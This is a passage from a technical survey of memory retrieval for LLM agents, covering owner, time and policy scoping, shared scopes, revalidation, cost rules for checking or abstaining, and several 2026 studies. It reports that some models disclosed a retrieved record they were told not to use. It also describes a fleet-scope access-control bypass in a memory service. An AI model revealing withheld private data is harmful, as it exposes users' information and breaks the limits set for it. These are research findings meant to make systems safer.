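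Wang and colleagues therefore go down each method's ranking until it has recovered at least 80% of the required records, and count violations only up to that point. If *E* is the set of required records and *M*ₖ the top *k* results, the cut-off is the smallest *k* for which

|*M*ₖ ∩ *E*| / |*E*| ≥ 0.8

A method that doesn't reach the target within the allowed number of results gets the worst possible score for that question. In the example, the first method fails, and the second succeeds with one violation.

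### Searching only the right person's memories

The main test used 3,767 questions and 182,908 memories from 87 user profiles. The researchers compared an embedding search of everyone's memories with the same search limited to the right profile. Each search could return 20 records. The violation rates below cover only questions that reached the 80% mark.

| Measure | Everyone's memories | Right profile only |
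|---|---|---|
| Required records found (%) | 43.2 | 53.3 |
| Questions that reached 80% (%) | 23.7 | 31.1 |
| Retrieved records with the wrong owner (%) | 8.4 | 0 |
| Retrieved records that broke a policy (%) | 9.4 | 10.1 |
| Retrieved records from the wrong time (%) | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Similarity calculations per question | 90,122 | 1,551 |

Limiting the search by owner improved both completeness and safety, which is unusual for a filter. Both improved because other people's records had been taking up places in the top 20. Most of the benefit was in completeness, with 87% of the improvement in the researchers' combined score coming from questions that newly reached the 80% completeness mark. More than two-thirds of questions still fell short of that mark. With 100 results instead of 20, 76.2% reached it, compared with 53.9% for the unrestricted search.

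Policy violations rose slightly. It makes sense that they didn't fall, because something a user has asked the assistant to forget still belongs to that user. Two human annotators who labeled 207 records for this kind of violation agreed hardly more often than chance would predict, so the rise means little and the policy labels are a weak basis for any conclusion.

Two further tests show that the benefit did not come simply from searching fewer records. A search of a random set of about the same size found only 6.1% of the required records. A search of a set of that size containing all the required records plus random others found 84.0%. The second result suggests that the required records are hardest to distinguish from the same person's other memories, which no owner filter can remove.

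Filtering after the search worked nearly as well if the search returned enough results. Taking the top 500 results and then removing other people's records recovered 53.1% of the required evidence. But the software still had to compare the question with every memory in the store.

Filtering by time was less successful. With 100 results, removing every outdated record regardless of the question lowered recall within the right profile from 86.6% to 82.4%, and the share of questions that reached the 80% mark from 76.2% to 67.2%. When questions about the past were exempt from the filter, recall still fell by 1.6 points, so some records labeled as outdated must have been needed for questions about the present.

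The owner filter also led to better answers. On 1,523 of the questions, accuracy rose by 5.3 points with DeepSeek V4 Pro, 6.6 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 6.8 with Gemini 3.6 Flash. The comparison can't separate the effect of removing other people's records from the effect of finding more of the right ones.

### When the labels are missing or wrong

If a store has no reliable labels, a team could ask a language model to judge from each record's text whether the record is eligible. Wang and colleagues tried this with two models on 72 questions, each with 20 candidate records.

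| Model | Violations caught (%) | Needed records rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.2 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.9 | 2.0 |

The model missed three-quarters of the violations. Rejecting 5.9% of the needed records might be acceptable if it had caught most of them. When the limit was tightened to 1% of needed records rejected, GPT-5.6 Sol caught no violations, and no setting for Gemini met the limit. Better models may not help much, because the text often lacks the necessary information. For example, one memory in the study describes how smoked trout and greens "felt connected to the morning at the market" but doesn't indicate whose morning it was.

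Owner labels can themselves be wrong. The researchers deliberately corrupted them to find the error rate at which the owner filter became worse than an unrestricted search. The filter kept its advantage with 10% of owner labels wrong or missing but not with 20%, and they tested no rates in between. The filter lost its advantage because of errors that hid a person's own records. When the errors only let in other people's records, the filter kept its overall advantage even at an error rate of 50%, but 16.7% of the retrieved content then belonged to the wrong owner, which would be unacceptable in most stores with private data.

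Policy and time filters were more sensitive to labeling errors. Wrongly marking 2% of records as forbidden or outdated was enough to make either filter worse than the owner filter alone. A team with good owner labels but poor policy and time labels may therefore do best to filter only by owner and pass on the remaining records with their dates.

Missing labels also make a store hard to audit. With nearly complete labels, between 11.8% and 12.6% of the records retrieved with the owner filter were inadmissible, compared with 18.7% to 19.5% without it. The upper figure in each range counts every unresolved record as inadmissible. When the researchers hid a fifth of the labels from the evaluation, the ranges widened to 9.5–30.2% and 15.0–36.4%, which overlap too much to tell from the labels alone which method is safer.

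### Questions that cross a boundary

The main test was designed so that every required record belonged to the right profile, which meant an accurate owner filter could not remove anything a question needed. Real questions sometimes need records from outside that profile. For example, if someone asks the deployment assistant which port "our service" should use to reach the billing service, the answer is in record 5, which a strict owner filter would withhold.

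*Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) measured this kind of loss in an assistant that helps a user finish messages such as "the standup with Alex is at". The assistant's memory can fail before the model starts writing, by supplying an outdated time, the time of a meeting with a different Alex, or nothing before the deadline for starting the reply.

Outdated values were the easiest to exclude. When the store retired values that had been replaced, none of 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value, compared with 70.3% when it did not. The test supplied a fixed list of the facts that could change, which made matching old and new versions much easier than it would be in ordinary conversation.

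Confusion between people survived that fix, because both people's facts were current. Deng and Sinchaisri compared several ways of dealing with it.

| Rule | Prompts with a wrong person's fact (%) | Facts about third parties found (%) | Clean prompts in the hardest same-name cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1 | 98.5 | 0 |
| Drop results that score well below the best | 0.8 | 97.5 | 90.8 |
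| Keep only facts about the person in the conversation | 0 | 2.0 | 100 |
| Estimate which person the user means | 3.2 | 98.5 | 100 |

The strict filter did exactly what its designers wanted and made the assistant nearly useless for questions about anyone outside the conversation. A test that asked only about the person being addressed would have given it a perfect score. The fourth rule loses far less. It gives each possible person *e* a score

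ψ(*e*) = *p*(*e*) + *g*(*e*) + 0.25 *r*(*e*)

Here *p* is 1 if the user is writing to that person and 0 otherwise, *g* measures how strongly memory associates that person with the recipient, and *r* starts at 1 and halves every 30 days after the last fact about them. The software turns the scores into probabilities, keeps facts about the most likely person and drops those about the other candidates. Someone who often comes up in conversations with the recipient can therefore be chosen even if they are not taking part in the current one.

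The cruder rule of dropping low-scoring results did better in ordinary cases and slightly worse in the hardest ones. A team could try it first, since it needs no information about who knows whom.

Neither approach helps if the store lists two people under the same name. Deng and Sinchaisri put all ten LoCoMo conversations into one store, where several speakers share a first name. For questions about those speakers, 54.3% of prompts contained a fact from another speaker's conversation. Filtering by participant reduced this only to 30.1%, because the software identified two different speakers only as "john". An account number or another unique identifier would avoid the problem.

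Speed depended more on the amount of retrieved text than on the search. Keyword search took about a quarter of a millisecond, and embedding search took about 18 milliseconds, too slow for a 10-millisecond deadline. But on the same machine, adding the retrieved facts to a small model's prompt delayed the first word of its answer from 0.33 to 1.22 seconds. A narrower scope would save time mainly if it reduced the number of records sent to the model.

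### What a shared scope contributes

For a team, the alternative to strict separation is a store with both private and shared parts. Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, tested one with five invented users and seven coding agents. Each memory goes into one of four scopes:

- **Pair:** one user working with one agent, for example a request for short replies from an agent that tends to ramble.
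- **User:** one user with any agent, for example a preferred date format.
- **Agent:** one agent with any user, for example a mistake that the agent tends to make with a tool.
- **Global:** everyone, for example a bug in a software library.

Two limits determine who may read a memory *e*. One is the set of user-agent pairs for which it is valid, *G*(*e*), and the other is the set that it can reach without exposing private information, *D*(*e*). The audience has to lie within both:

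Aud(*e*) ⊆ *G*(*e*) ∩ *D*(*e*)

To enforce the second limit, the system, MIXUA, splits each task's history into reusable and protected parts and gives them to separate language models. Anything written from the protected part can go only into the user's own scopes.

The agents did three rounds of programming and spreadsheet tasks. Users stated their document preferences, such as file name and section order, only in the first round. The table shows how many more tasks the agents passed in the later rounds than agents without memory did, overall and on tasks that only other users with other agents had tried before.

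| Scopes in the store | Gain overall (points) | Gain on tasks tried only by others (points) | Preferences followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 15.3 | 13.0 | 90 |
| All but global | 9.0 | 4.6 | 90 |
| All but user | 10.5 | 8.8 | 81 |
| All but agent | 14.8 | 12.5 | 91 |
| All but pair | 15.2 | 12.3 | 93 |
| Global only | 11.5 | 8.9 | 11 |
| Pair only | 4.3 | 1.6 | 80 |

Removing the global scope eliminated 6.3 points of the 15.3-point gain, and nearly two-thirds of the gain on tasks that only others had tried. This is the best available estimate of what a team loses by keeping memories separate. But these memories are mostly lessons about how to do a task, which are more widely useful than facts such as a port number, so the estimate may not apply to a store of facts.

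A store with only a global scope has the opposite weakness. Agents using it followed 11% of the stated preferences, the same share as agents without memory.

The agent and pair scopes contributed almost nothing to these results, but they mattered in tests designed to need them. Some users asked for information about their work to stay with one agent. That information appeared in the memory shown to their other agents in 95% of cases without the pair scope, and in 22% with all four scopes.

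Sharing seldom exposed the private facts that the researchers had planted in the agents' files. The researchers checked each of four versions of the system about 18,000 times for private facts in scopes where they did not belong, and found four leaks in one version and none in the others. Users' preferences appeared in other users' memories more often, in 0.9% to 4.8% of checks.

None of the four scopes covers a team. Record 5 would have to go into either one billing engineer's private memory or the memory everyone shares. Wang, Unal and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave group scopes to future work.

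The billing example also shows why a store should record what a fact is about separately from who may read it, instead of using a single "owner" field for both. The billing team might let every team see its port. The software could then use record 5 to answer another team's question about reaching the billing service, but would exclude it from that team's question about "our service" because it describes the wrong service.

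### Following links to related records

Some questions need two records that share few words. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Evaluation of LLM Memory Retrieval* (Flynt, 2026) gives the example of a question about the dependencies and failure modes of an authentication service. One record describes the service's link to Redis, a database, and another describes Redis itself. Mem0 had stored the connection correctly, but its search missed the record about Redis. It returned 1 of the 2 records needed (a recall of 0.5), along with 17 irrelevant ones (a precision of 1/18, or 0.06).

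Flynt's system, Tenure, first removes records that belong to another user, an inactive project or an earlier version of a fact. It then ranks the rest by whether they match the names in the question. If a selected record lists related records, Tenure loads those directly rather than searching for them. Each related record must also be eligible, because following links could otherwise bring excluded records back into the prompt.

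Flynt scored 13 systems on which records they returned, without asking a model to write an answer. These are some of the averages.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Open Knowledge Format | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Plain embedding search | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Mem0 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

High recall means little here because the main store has only 35 records, and a system that returns half of them will usually include the right one. Tenure's perfect score isn't strong evidence either, since Flynt built both the system and the test. As a deliberate tradeoff, Tenure will also miss a record the first time someone uses a new name for something. Later searches can find the record once the software has added the new name as an alias, but these first misses could be frequent in a store where people seldom ask the same thing twice.

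### One unguarded path is enough

A scope rule protects records only if every way of reading them applies it. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, state the requirement formally. If *R* is the set of records that agent *a* receives, then for every record *m*,

*m* ∈ *R* ⟹ *a* has permission to read *m*

They tested this on MemClaw, their own commercial memory service. It divides each customer's agents into groups called fleets, and an agent with the lowest level of write access should be able to read only its own fleet's records. On May 30, 2026, such an agent read another fleet's record by requesting it directly by its identifier. The software had identified the agent, but the code for direct requests checked only that the agent and the record belonged to the same customer.

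The company fixed this the next day. In a new test, the software refused all 36 requests that it should have refused and allowed all 36 from agents with permission to read other fleets' records. It also allowed all 12 requests for records in the agent's own fleet.

The new test covered only direct requests. In the original tests, searches that specified a single fleet returned a record from outside the permitted scope in 72 of 164 cases (44%) and missed an eligible record in 4 of 28 (14%). These searches used a key with access to all of the customer's records, so the errors reflect an unreliable filter rather than agents exceeding their permissions. A separate test found no leaks in 80 searches from other fleets, which suggests the leak rate depends heavily on the records and questions.

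The researchers tested their own service with a single customer, so they could not check whether one customer's agents could read another's records. Their finding is still useful because the mistake they found is easy to make. Flynt mentions a similar mistake in another product, AgentMemory, whose users traced leaks between agents to a shared search function that left out the agent filter.

Methods that only rank likely records higher offer no such protection. Deng and Sinchaisri warn that their estimate of which Alex the user means is meant to improve relevance and does not control access. A wrong guess could put a fact from one relationship into a message to someone else.

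Relying on the model to withhold a record it has retrieved is also risky. In 16 invented scenarios, Wang and colleagues gave models a relevant record that they were not supposed to use. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash never disclosed its contents, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in about 16% more cases than when the record was absent. Claude Opus 5's disclosure rate rose by 12.5 points, which could be due to chance with so few scenarios.

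### Lessons that worked under other conditions

A lesson, like a fact, may hold only under certain conditions. Suppose the deployment assistant has confirmed several times on the test servers, where interruptions are harmless, that restarting the service fixes a failed release. On the live servers, the same restart could disconnect customers. The lesson is verified and has the right owner, but the checks cover only the test servers.

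*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined how often the lessons an agent writes down after each task cause harm outside the situations that produced them. The researchers measured each lesson's effect on similar tasks, on tasks that looked similar but called for different behavior, and on tasks the agent could already do. Many lessons improved performance on the similar tasks but worsened it on those that only looked similar. Broad lessons did more damage than specific ones, and narrowing the conditions under which a harmful lesson applied often preserved its benefit.

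Their system therefore stores each lesson with a precondition and tries it out before adopting it. It adopts the lesson only if three things hold:

- The average gain on tasks where it should help is high enough.
- The share of failures on cases designed to expose overgeneralization is low enough.
- The average damage to tasks that the agent already solves is low enough.

If a useful lesson fails only in an identifiable kind of case, the software narrows the lesson's precondition once and repeats the tests. It later retrieves the lesson only when the situation matches that precondition. With this procedure, 3.6% of the adopted lessons turned out to be harmful.

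*Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) describes StepLearn, which limits lessons by environment and website. An agent can use a new lesson immediately, but the lesson enters verified memory only after evidence from later episodes supports it. This guards against lessons that worked once by luck. But if the later episodes were all under the same conditions, they would provide no evidence about how the lesson works under different ones.

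Conditions also affect whether two lessons conflict. "Restart after a failed release" and "never restart without approval" are compatible if the first applies to test servers and the second to live ones. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift*, build this into their definition of a contradiction. Two instructions *u* and *v* contradict each other only if

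- the situations in which they apply overlap, and
- no one could follow both in those situations.

Hsu and Lu's system, GRACE, divides an agent's standing instructions into individual rules and facts, and records which ones support, refine or follow which others. After a batch of tasks, a language model proposes changes based on the agent's failures. The software then gathers the instructions within three links of each change, and a model checks them for contradictions and duplicates. GRACE repeats this check with a wider radius before updating the instructions. The check is "scoped" in that it covers the instructions near a change instead of the whole text.

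The test of GRACE used customer-service tasks for a telephone company, alternating between periods of mostly picture-message problems and periods of mostly mobile-data problems. With its starting instructions, the agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved 9.1% of 66 separate test tasks in all three attempts. After ten updates, the averages over five runs were as follows.

| How the software maintained the instructions | Tasks solved in all three attempts (%) |
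|---|---|
| One text, with a general instruction to avoid conflicts | 19.1 |
| Linked rules, without the local check | 24.8 |
| Linked rules with the local check (GRACE) | 66.1 |

The local check seems to account for most of the difference, although GRACE also used about six model calls per update, compared with one for the single text. Hsu and Lu followed one run of each method through every change in the mix of tasks. At one point, reliability on mobile-data problems fell by 23 points with GRACE and later recovered, while with the single text it fell by 50 points and never recovered.

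This experiment suggests that an agent can keep rules for several situations at once if the software tracks how they relate. It doesn't test whether an agent should reuse a verified lesson under new conditions, because the agent read all of its instructions every time and the same kinds of problems kept returning in different proportions. Tang and colleagues' tests provide more direct evidence on reuse, and they suggest caution. In the deployment assistant's store, the lesson about restarts should include the condition "on test servers". For a live release, the software should treat the lesson as an unverified suggestion.

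## When to check a record again, search further or decline to answer

If the deployment assistant treats the lesson as a suggestion, it must decide before restarting a live server whether to follow the lesson, check it, look for more evidence or ask a person. A verified-only filter fixes such decisions in advance, in the same way for every question. The alternative is to retrieve more widely among the records the agent may use, give the reader each record's date and status, and decide when a record is used.

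GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, postpones the check in this way. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes storing each memory with references to the code that supports it. GitHub considered cleaning up the store in the background instead, but expected this to be complex and expensive, and Copilot would still have needed to handle changes when it read a memory. *Agentic memory for GitHub Copilot is in public preview* (GitHub, 2026) adds that Copilot checks memories against the current code before using them and that they expire after 28 days.

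Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?*, an October 2026 guide for developers, gives similar advice for business data, as recommended practice rather than a test result. In its example, a manager told an assistant that a project would finish on December 15, and the official schedule later moved the date to November 18. Microsoft advises keeping the manager's preferred report format in memory but fetching the date from the schedule. If the schedule is unavailable, the assistant may show the stored date only if company policy permits it, and must include the date's source and time.

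Many facts have no schedule or code to check against. The reason for a decision, for example, may exist only in the source log.

### Going back to the source log

*From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TierMem, a memory system that answers from short summaries when it can and consults the source log when it can't. This helps because software writes the summaries before anyone knows what the questions will be. A summary that turns "severe peanut allergy" into "dietary preferences" doesn't help someone who asks whether a snack is safe.

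TierMem works in five steps:

1. **Save the log.** The software stores the conversation in pages of about 1,000 tokens, which it never edits. When a page is full, a language model summarizes it, and the software links each summary to its page.
2. **Search the summaries.** A question arrives, and an embedding search finds the closest summaries.
3. **Judge whether they suffice.** A small language model, called the router, reads the question and the summaries. It decides whether to answer from them or consult the log.
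4. **Consult the log.** The system reads the linked pages first. If these aren't enough, it can search for others, in at most three rounds.
5. **Write the findings back.** A language model selects relevant and specific facts from the pages, and the software adds them to the summaries with links to their sources.

To train the router, Zhu and colleagues answered each training question both from the summaries and from the log. The router learned to consult the log when only the log led to a correct answer. Its training reward included a small penalty for each search of the log and a larger one for each unnecessary search.

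The table compares TierMem with two versions of the same system, one that uses only summaries and one that always consults the log. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the answers, and a language model graded them.

| Benchmark and method | Correct answers (%) | Input tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, summaries alone | 75.5 | 260 | 1.2 |
| LoCoMo, TierMem | 85.1 | 3,980 | 6.8 |
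| LoCoMo, log every time | 87.3 | 7,398 | 17.2 |
| LongMemEval, summaries alone | 67.8 | 380 | 5.4 |
| LongMemEval, TierMem | 75.2 | 4,895 | 10.0 |
| LongMemEval, log every time | 80.8 | 7,298 | 13.6 |

On LoCoMo, TierMem recovers about four-fifths of the accuracy that the summaries lose, and it uses 46% fewer input tokens than always consulting the log. Zhu and colleagues report a saving of 54.1% because they leave out the 584 tokens that the router reads for each question. On LongMemEval, TierMem recovers only 57% of the lost accuracy.

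On LongMemEval's questions about facts that have changed, TierMem recovers none of the accuracy lost by using summaries instead of the log. It answered 74.4% of these correctly, compared with 75.6% for the summaries alone and 84.6% for the log. This is probably because an outdated summary can look like a complete answer, and the router checks whether the evidence is complete, not whether it is current. If the reviewer question retrieved a summary with the wording of record 1, the router would find an explicit answer, "one reviewer", and would probably not look for the September message.

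The router also makes many unnecessary searches. It consulted the log for 601 of the 1,540 LoCoMo questions, and for 339 of them the summaries alone would have given a correct answer. Consulting the log corrected 170 wrong answers but made 26 correct ones wrong. The router also failed to consult the log for 28% of the questions that needed it.

The links from summaries to pages seem to help a little. Accuracy on LoCoMo was 85.1% with them and 83.6% without. Among questions for which both versions consulted the log, 31 were answered correctly only with the links and 25 only without them, so the benefit could be due to chance.

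The researchers switched off the fifth step for these comparisons and tested it separately by asking the same 1,540 questions three times. The system saved its findings between rounds. The number of questions it answered from summaries rose from 932 to 1,224, the average number of tokens fell by 38%, and accuracy stayed at about 85%. Repeating identical questions is the best case for saved findings, so real users would benefit less. The findings are "verified" only in that a language model found support for them in the log, so they can go out of date like any other record.

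### When a check is worth its cost

TierMem's router considers only the question and the evidence. Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on what happens if the record is wrong.

Suppose a record is false with probability *p*, and acting on a false record costs *L*. Declining to act costs *A*, perhaps because a person has to step in, and a check that is always right costs *c*. The agent has three options, with these expected costs:

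- Act without checking: *pL*
- Abstain: *A*
- Check first: *c* + *pA*

The last formula assumes that the agent acts if the check confirms the record and abstains if it doesn't. The agent pays *c* every time and *A* only when the record is false. Checking is therefore cheaper than acting when

*L* > *A* + *c*/*p*

and cheaper than abstaining when

*c* < (1 − *p*)*A*

If *p* is 0.1, *A* is 10 and *c* is 1, the expected loss from checking is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. The expected loss is 10 from abstaining and 0.1*L* from acting without checking. The agent should therefore act without checking only if *L* is below 20.

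The right decision about Record 4, the unverified maintenance window, depends on how the answer will be used. Suppose the record has a 10% chance of being wrong and checking it takes one minute. If a colleague is only planning their weekend, a wrong answer might lose them 5 minutes, so the expected loss from answering unchecked is half a minute. That is less time than the check takes, so the assistant should just answer. If the assistant is about to shut down a service that customers use, a mistake might lose people 1,000 minutes. The expected loss from acting unchecked is then 100 minutes, so the assistant should check first. A verified-only filter withholds the record in both cases.

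The threshold for checking still depends on the record's reliability. It rises from 20 to 110 when *p* is 0.01 and falls to 12 when *p* is 0.5. Because *p* grows with the time since the last check, even a verified record eventually needs another check before an important action.

Some checks return the right value. If the assistant queries the deployment system for the current maintenance window, it can proceed without abstaining even if record 4 is wrong. The expected loss from checking is then just *c*, and checking is worthwhile whenever *L* exceeds *c*/*p*, or 10 in this example. This is an advantage of checking a live system over checking the source log, in addition to the live system being more current.

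### When the check itself can be wrong

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, extend this reasoning to imperfect checks. Suppose a check gives the right result with probability *r*, whether the record is true or false. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a record is false after the check has confirmed it is

*p*⁺ = *p*(1 − *r*) / [(1 − *p*)*r* + *p*(1 − *r*)]

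and after the check has contradicted it,

*p*⁻ = *pr* / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) + *pr*]

With the earlier numbers and a check that is right 90% of the time, *p*⁺ is about 0.012 and *p*⁻ is 0.5. The check confirms the record 82% of the time and contradicts it 18% of the time. If the agent acts after a confirmation and abstains otherwise, the expected cost is

1 + 0.18 × 10 + 0.01*L* = 2.8 + 0.01*L*

The last term is there because in 1% of cases the record is false and the check confirms it anyway. Comparing this cost with 0.1*L* for acting and 10 for abstaining gives three ranges:

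| Cost of acting on a false record | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 31 | Act without checking |
| Between about 31 and 720 | Check, then act or abstain |
| Above 720 | Abstain without checking |

In the last range, a mistake is so harmful that the 1.2% chance of error after a confirmation is still too high, or so close to the limit that the check isn't worth running. For these most dangerous actions, the agent needs a better check or a person. The check also has no value if *L* is below 20, because the agent would act even after a contradiction.

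The argument also shows why an agent cannot make the decision using only a score computed from the record, such as a "verified" mark, which is a score with two values. Wang and colleagues give the example of a shipping address that a user supplied sixty days ago, with nothing to contradict it and a recorded confidence of 0.72. An agent can reasonably send printed documents there without asking but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. Any score based on the record's age, source and confidence is the same for both shipments, so an agent that applies a cut-off to that score has to treat them alike.

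### Testing a gate that considers the action

Wang and colleagues built AMV-Guard, which sits between an agent's plan and its actions. For each action that would change something, it identifies the facts the action depends on and estimates how likely each is to be wrong. It then picks the check with the greatest expected benefit, updates its estimates and repeats this until no further check is worth making. The agent then either takes the action or abstains. If a check shows that a needed fact is wrong, the agent can make a new plan.

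The main test used ToolSandbox, which simulates tools for tasks such as sending messages and changing phone settings. The researchers altered the simulated world after the agent had stored its memories, so that two-thirds of the proposed actions became harmful. The table gives results for a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, averaged over three runs of 640 cases.

| Policy | Harmful actions let through (%) | Average cost of checks | Cases with an approved action (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
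|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.7 | 0 | 100 | 68.2 |
| Check everything | 23.7 | 1.98 | 62.7 | 74.6 |
| Static version of AMV-Guard | 0 | 1.84 | 38.8 | 72.3 |
| AMV-Guard | 0 | 1.22 | 44.2 | 73.9 |

Checking everything still let many harmful actions through, probably because some checks in the test were unreliable and some facts had no check. AMV-Guard blocked all of these actions, let through every safe one and spent a third less on checks than the static version. When the researchers also counted mistakes in the plan itself, 7.0% of episodes ended in harm.

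A separate experiment varied the stakes while holding the action and the memory fixed. AMV-Guard checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. It let through no harmful high-loss actions, while a version that ignored the stakes let through 64.2%.

The results were less impressive on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, where the researchers used only the system's decision rule. AMV-Guard reduced harmful actions from 19.0% to 7.9%, but it allowed only 70.5% of safe actions, and the share of completed tasks fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. Checking everything cut task completion to 11.0%.

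The method depends on two inputs that a team may not have. Someone has to estimate how serious each kind of mistake is, and the software has to identify the facts an action depends on, because it can't check a fact it misses. On unfamiliar tools and wording, AMV-Guard identified 92% to 96% of the critical facts, and 8% to 15% of cases ended in a harmful action.

### Which records do agents choose to check?

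An agent often has time to check only a few of the records it relies on. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* measures how well language models choose which ones to check.

In the main scenario, an agent that manages growth for a software company inherits six one-line memories. One is a record that promotional prices brought in new customers but reduced renewals, with advice not to use them again. A newer document withdraws that advice, but nobody has updated the memory. The agent may open the source documents behind two of the six memories, and would see the newer document if it opened the right one. A competitor then cuts its prices, which makes a promotion tempting.

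Six Claude and GPT models opened the document behind the warning in 20.1% of 900 episodes and in 23.1% of another 900 with new wording. Opening two of the six documents at random would have included it 33.3% of the time. When the researcher replaced the warning with neutral text, the models opened the same document in 66.9% and 72.9% of episodes. Models apparently check a memory less often when it reads like a settled rule, though the experiment doesn't establish why.

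To find out what the neglected check was worth, the researcher let the agent name its two choices and then sometimes changed what it received:

- **Own choice:** the two documents it had named.
- **Assigned critical check:** the document behind the warning, plus one of the agent's own choices.
- **Assigned other check:** a random document about something else, plus one of its own choices.

The agent received two documents in every condition. The table shows how often its decision agreed with the current document when the warning was out of date.

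| Test | Own choice (%) | Assigned critical check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario, six models | 22.7 | 96.7 |
| New wording, six models | 25.3 | 98.0 |
| Choosing a supplier, six models | 25.3 | 86.7 |
| Choosing a supplier, corrected text | 24.0 | 97.3 |
| Main scenario, ten other models | 36.8 | 98.8 |

The supplier scenario was a held-out test in a different field. Its original text mistakenly gave the agent three days to replace a supplier, although bringing in the new one took six weeks. Of the 20 agents that saw the current document and still didn't switch, 17 cited the deadline. The researcher corrected the sentence, reran the test and reported both results.

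The models could use the correction once they had it. In the main run, all 32 agents that chose to open the right document followed it, compared with 2 of the 118 that didn't open it. In a later run that assigned documents to agents, the critical document produced an increase of 80.7 points. A document about something else produced an increase of 7.3 points, which could be due to chance. The benefit therefore came mainly from the document's content rather than from receiving a document the agent hadn't requested.

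A real system could not use the assigned check, because it depended on the researcher knowing in advance which memory was out of date. A simpler remedy was to tell the agent to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the actions it is considering. In a store with three such memories, this raised the share of decisions in line with the current document from 10.7% to 100%. Telling the agent to prefer the oldest memories made no difference. Showing the date of the latest source document also made no difference, although dates help readers choose between two versions they already have.

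The successful instruction is consistent with the cost rule because it directs checks to records that could change the action. But the outdated warning in this test always concerned the tempting action. In a store with hundreds of valid restrictions, the agent could use its two checks on restrictions that still hold. Agents opened the critical document 5.3% of the time when allowed one check, 17.0% with two and 88.7% with four. If each check uses few resources, a team may do better to allow more checks than to refine how the agent chooses them.

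### Stored answers that used to work

Some systems count how often a stored answer succeeds and fails, and drop the answer when the count gets too low, rather than choosing individual checks. In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested this on answers that an agent saves to avoid repeating several steps of reasoning.

Researchers tested five open models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, on a long stream of questions about a database whose facts changed along the way. Two counters modeled on the memory systems ExpeL and ACE gave between 7.0 and 13.5 times as many stale answers as the researchers' method, when neither received any notice of the changes. With Qwen3-8B, the counters gave 967 and 946 stale answers per 10,000 questions, and the researchers' method gave 72. Accuracy differed much less, at about 61% to 62% for the counters and 65% for the researchers'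 method.

Counters react late because failures must first cancel out past successes, as with TEPA's basic rule for revoking lessons, and because most counters give a success and a failure equal weight. Suppose a stored answer normally fails 5% of the time, and a change in the facts raises this to 25%. In every hundred uses, the counter goes up 75 times and down 25 times, so the answer's trust score keeps rising.

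The remedy is to weight each result by how strongly it indicates a change. If *q*₀ is the normal failure rate and *q*₁ the rate after a change, the suspicion score changes by

ln(*q*₁/*q*₀) after a failure and ln[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)] after a success

If healthy answers fail 5% of the time and outdated ones 25%, the log-likelihood ratios are about 1.61 for a failure and −0.24 for a success, so one failure should count as much as about seven successes. With weights of +7 and −1, a healthy answer's score tends to fall by 60 points per hundred uses, and an outdated one's tends to rise by 100. The software never lets the score go below zero, so old successes can't offset later failures, and it retires the answer when the score reaches a limit. When the researchers applied each rule to the same 156 outdated answers, about half were still in use at the end under the two counters, compared with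 2% under the weighted score.

The full method also tests each new answer before relying on it, by comparing the stored answer with fresh reasoning on a sample of questions until there is strong evidence that reuse is worthwhile. In one example this took 33 checked results. If the software checks one use in ten, 33 checks take about 330 uses, and an answer to a rare question may go out of date before it qualifies.

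Like a verified-only filter, this requirement holds back good answers that are still being tested. On a set of real changes from Wikidata, where only a few percent of the answers to a typical question changed each year, the counters gave three times as many stale answers as one version of the new method but were 3.5 points more accurate overall, because they used many good answers that the new method was still testing. The method also needs an exact way to check whether an answer is right, such as a database query or a software test, and few conversational memories have one.

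### What each mistake costs

An agent that decides at the moment of use can check too much or too little, wait too long for a result, or decline to answer too often. The cost rule measures these mistakes on one scale. The table again uses *p* = 0.1, *A* = 10 and *c* = 1, except in the last row, where a slow check raises *c* to 15.

| Mistake | Cost if the record is false (*L*) | Best choice and its cost | Cost of the mistaken choice | Avoidable cost |
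|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded check | 5 | Act, 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Missing check | 1,000 | Check, 2 | 100 | 98 |
| Needless abstention | 1,000 | Check, 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Waiting for a slow check | 1,000 | Abstain, 10 | 16 | 6 |

Skipping one needed check loses as much as making about 65 unneeded ones, but whether to check everything depends on how many lookups have high stakes. If one in a hundred does, checking all of them wastes about 149 units on the other 99, which is more than the 98 lost by checking nothing. If one in fifty does, checking everything is better than checking nothing. An agent that can tell high-stakes lookups from the rest avoids both losses, and even a rough list of dangerous actions would be a start.

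Delay matters most when a person is waiting. TierMem took an average of 5.5 seconds longer per question than using summaries alone. That is hardly noticeable before a software release but awkward in a spoken conversation.

### Declining as a design choice

All of these calculations assume that the agent stops when it should. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but a single change in the other means that it should decline or ask a question. A model gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always declining scores zero.

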